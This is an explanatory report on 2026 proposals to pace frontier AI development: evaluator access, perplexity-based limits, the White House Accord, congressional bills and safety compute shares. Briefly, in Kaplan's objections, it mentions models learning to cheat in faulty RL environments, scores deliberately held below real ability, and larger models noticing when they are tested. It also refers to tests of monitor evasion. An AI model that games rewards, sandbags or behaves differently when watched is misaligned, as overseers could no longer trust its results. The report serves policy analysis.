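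The rules on publication matter as much as access. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. This compromise works fairly well for technical claims, which Apollo can often check in the data. It works less well for finding out whether a manager pressed staff to call a model safe, because the only evidence may be what people say.

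With its current access, METR could probably verify some things about Anthropic that outsiders have had to take on trust. It could compare a risk report with the evidence behind it, and check training records to see whether a delayed run really had not started. Anthropic's duty to delay also depends on whether a rival is about to build an equally capable model, which METR could not check. As a single nonprofit, METR also has limited capacity. Between 20 October and 5 November it published two reviews of Anthropic's risk report and a study of OpenAI's monitoring, and it is now working inside both companies.

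No evaluator can stop a training run or a release. OpenAI could also end its outside evaluation programme without breaking either of its frameworks. In the Preparedness Framework, it promises outside testing only in some cases and "when available and feasible", and under the Frontier Governance Framework it "may" ask outside experts for advice. The Illinois auditors will have a firmer position than the evaluators from 2028, because the law requires companies to hire them to check compliance.

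## Proposals for limits that bind every leading developer

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company can see what the other is doing, as OpenAI complained in its statement of 30 November. Each can either continue or pause alone, which might make it fall behind its competitors without achieving anything. During 2026, lab employees, company leaders and members of Congress proposed several ways to hold every leading developer to the same limits.

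### The July letter and Amodei's plans

On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). More than 1,300 people eventually signed, and the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic backed the letter (Fist and Khan, *Should we pace AI self-improvement*).

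The letter has no trigger, required safeguard or enforcer, and it does not ask any company to slow down. That probably helped so many people from rival companies agree on it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause, but wanted to be able to slow down later with a third party's support.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September. He had seen little point in the pause that some people called for in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show what can go wrong, so he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

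- Each company admits embedded evaluators, who can check whether it keeps its commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic took the first step immediately. Amodei did not say how fast was too fast, or who would decide.

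Amodei's November essay is more specific and proposes five principles for US legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Every leading developer would let evaluators work inside the company, wait before using a powerful new model to build its successor, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

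Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* describes a proposed wait for frontier models with substantially greater capabilities than earlier ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it considerably. Under the assumptions by which Anthropic's own 14-day wait slows research by about 1%, a 90-day wait would slow it by 7.5%. That is still a small slowdown, so the agency's power to extend the wait may matter more than its initial length.

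AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. If a company produced a new model every four months, its researchers would be working with one that was two or three generations old.

Mowshowitz supports Amodei's principles but doubts that they include strong enough enforcement. He expects that xAI or Meta could easily game a required risk report, and asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. The power to block a model would give the government a real sanction, but the government would still need staff who could tell a sound safety argument from a weak one, and it would have to compete with the labs to hire them.

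### Perplexity as a shared measure

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki suggested that developers commit not to cross common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Every developer would measure the limits in the same way. His example of a milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

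Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester takes a text that the model has not seen and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, where *n* = *N*:

perplexity = exp( −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N* )

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, the average is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4, the same as for guessing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

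OpenAI reports the average before taking the exponential, which researchers call log-perplexity or pretraining loss. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) and GPT-4 about 0.91 (2.5). OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics when it moved to a model that scored about 0.76 (2.1). Pachocki expects more such jumps between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what the new abilities will be.

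Pachocki prefers perplexity to ordinary benchmarks because it stays useful for longer. Models soon get nearly everything right on a benchmark and testers must write a new one, but OpenAI has tracked the same kind of loss for years. A company can also measure perplexity without knowing which dangerous abilities to look for. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than research on alignment and monitoring could keep up. Perplexity would register those advances whether people or machines made them. A limit on training compute could miss them, because a more efficient method produces a better model with the same compute.

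Eight days later, in OpenAI's statement, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, endorsed the measure "alongside other evaluations" and said the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the models. They also proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human ability, even if developers learn to align it perfectly, because people might be unable to control something they can't understand. This goes beyond the existing frameworks, which always let a company proceed if its safeguards are good enough. Altman and Brockman would let the limits move as safeguards improve and people become more capable.

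### The objections to a perplexity limit

Pachocki himself lists four problems. Labs use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It leaves out progress made after pretraining, such as models learning to reason step by step. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because part of any text is unpredictable. Near that floor, a tiny improvement in perplexity could mean a large gain in ability, so regulators would have to set later limits ever closer together.

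Perplexity scores are hard to compare even when two labs use the same text, because the labs may divide it into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte text equally well overall, but the first divides it into 250 tokens and the second into 200. If the first model has a perplexity of 4, the second has a perplexity of about 5.7, because it makes fewer but harder predictions. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft has suggested measuring bits per byte instead. In this example, both models would score 0.5. Microsoft could already report a comparable score of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, because it has access to OpenAI's test data and divides text in the same way. Other labs would need a new test set, which someone would have to keep out of their training data.

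The most damaging evidence comes from Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. On 4 December he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. The main one is that RL can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports:

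| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable.

Kaplan also warns that companies could game the measure by making their models score below their real ability to stay within a limit. If the test used code, for instance, a company could leave code out of pretraining and teach the model to program afterwards.

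His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more RL, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic's experiment with faulty RL environments gives this some support. Kaplan adds that Anthropic's models with more pretraining behave better in its automated tests for misalignment. For example, Haiku 5.5 scores 3.19 and the much larger Fable 5.2 scores 2.67, where lower is better. But he concedes that larger models are also more aware of being tested, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

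These figures are a strong case against using perplexity alone, but neither Pachocki nor Altman and Brockman proposed that. OpenAI has yet to say which other measurements it would add, and they would have to measure most of what RL contributes. Perplexity may also be more useful now than Kaplan's examples suggest. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but have improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit that missed most of the progress up to 2025 might reflect more of the progress that follows.

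Kaplan would combine benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors, and a waiting period before a new model helps build the next one. This covers far more of the danger, but it would be harder to turn into a limit that nobody can dispute. METR's estimate of the recent speed-up at Anthropic had a wide range, and a company close to a legal limit would argue for the lowest figure in that range.

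Pachocki's plan also sets no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. He did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers: a company sets up internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, has an internal team check those controls, brings in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoints an independent board committee to oversee all of this.

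The Accord's signatories promised to audit their safeguards but did not agree on how good the safeguards must be. The Accord sets no capability threshold at which anyone must stop, and no penalty. Donald Trump, the US president, called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

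The agreement could still lead to stricter rules, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which the government could later write into law. A White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Bills that would let the government block a model

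Only a law could bind a developer that refuses to join a voluntary agreement. On 23 July, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act. It would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems.

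The July bill would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A Senate draft from September would also have overridden state AI laws, while giving the government power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A company might have gained from that exchange if federal officials rarely used their power, because the state laws make it follow its own framework.

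By early December, Congress had three more serious proposals, and none of them would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The revised FRONTIER Act, now led by Trahan without Obernolte, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
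- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses pacing. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to observe limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues think the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt almost at once, but most of the draft's other measures would take 18 months to start. OpenAI and Anthropic have been releasing stronger models every few months, so the first model the rules applied to could be several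 generations beyond today's.

| Plan | Trigger | Required safeguard | Enforcer | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | None | None; asks for tools to slow development | None | None yet |
| Amodei's three steps, September | Unspecified | Common standards and limits on pace | Companies, later governments | Embedded evaluators |
| White House Accord, September | None; applies to all frontier development | Four layers of controls and audits | None | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee |
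| Pachocki's common limits, November | A perplexity limit, not yet set | A milestone in understanding and monitoring | Developers' own commitments | Published scores; no verifier named |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Successive capability thresholds | Sufficient safeguards, with monitoring first | Unspecified | Perplexity and other evaluations |
| Amodei's five principles, November | Training, internal use or release of a frontier model | Risk assessment, tests, safety thresholds and a 60-to-90-day wait | Government | Independent testers and embedded evaluators |
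| FRONTIER Act, revised | A dangerous model | No binding federal standards | Commerce Department | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Government approval | Commerce Department | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Internal use or release | Government standards, possibly limits on growth | Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside companies |

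### The one plan with a safety share

None of the plans in the table sets a share of compute, staff or money for safety. Most set conditions for proceeding, as the companies' frameworks do. Officials could use the SAFE AI Act's limits on inputs to cap the compute that goes into a frontier model, but a company could use the remaining compute for serving customers rather than for safety work.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies how AI may develop, proposes a minimum share of compute for safety research. In its example, companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Companies could also meet the safety minimum by giving compute to outside nonprofits. To discourage them from passing off capability research as safety work, the proposal would require them to publish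 the code and results, with limited exceptions, so that every competitor would benefit from any capability research they paid for.

This is a clever answer to relabelling, but safety researchers may avoid experimenting on the company's best models and code if they then have to publish them, which could make their work less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked.

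In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical disclosure, a lab uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% to serve customers. The full version of the plan would require at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The lab would have to cut capability research to less than a twelfth of its former share and find customers for almost four times as much compute. The plan would therefore severely slow AI progress as well as reserve compute for safety.

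The AI Futures Project would ideally replace fixed shares of compute with a cap on the risk each company creates, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors. A cap would slow dangerous work without slowing safe work. But its proponents admit that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked, whereas compute minimums would apply to every company equally.

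### Competition law, incumbents and China

Competition law normally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Companies could instead each adopt the same limit separately, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea. They can also publish comparable figures without an agreement. But a company can later drop a limit it adopted on its own, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. A law would remove the need for an agreement between rivals and prevent individual companies from dropping the limit.

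Laws can also protect the companies that help write them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules designed for labs with large legal teams would let incumbents shut out newcomers, and that Amodei doesn't say who would keep the regulator honest (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). Rules limited to frontier models would spare most start-ups, though they would make it harder for one to reach the frontier. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with the federal law. A company seeking protection would probably leave out both provisions. The concern about the regulator is harder to answer and is a good reason to prefer published standards to case-by-case permission. Nolan reports that in the two months before the July letter, the Trump administration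 had been restricting and selectively releasing frontier models with few rules and little transparency.

The most common objection is that China would overtake the United States if American labs slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones. Chinese labs learn from the answers of American models, published methods and stolen secrets, and they can use efficiency gains that American labs have already proven. If American labs slow down, Chinese labs have less to follow. The article concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that longer testing before release might not shrink it at all.

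These rough estimates support a slowdown much better than a complete stop. If American labs stopped advancing, Chinese labs could keep learning from existing models and might catch up in about six months. A long stop would therefore need an agreement that included China, or much tighter control of the advanced chips it buys.

### The case for stopping

Some critics think pacing is far too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban the development of superintelligence, which they define partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities. Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". Under such a ban, a company could never gain permission to continue by improving its safeguards, so officials would not have to judge whether those safeguards were sufficient. They would still have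 to judge whether a model was superintelligent, which could be difficult because today's models already surpass people at some tasks and fail at others.

Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, he and his critics disagree mostly about whether such an agreement is achievable, and better ways of verifying what other countries do could narrow that disagreement. If he would not, the disagreement rests on his confidence that AI can be built safely, which Mowshowitz says Amodei asserts without explaining.
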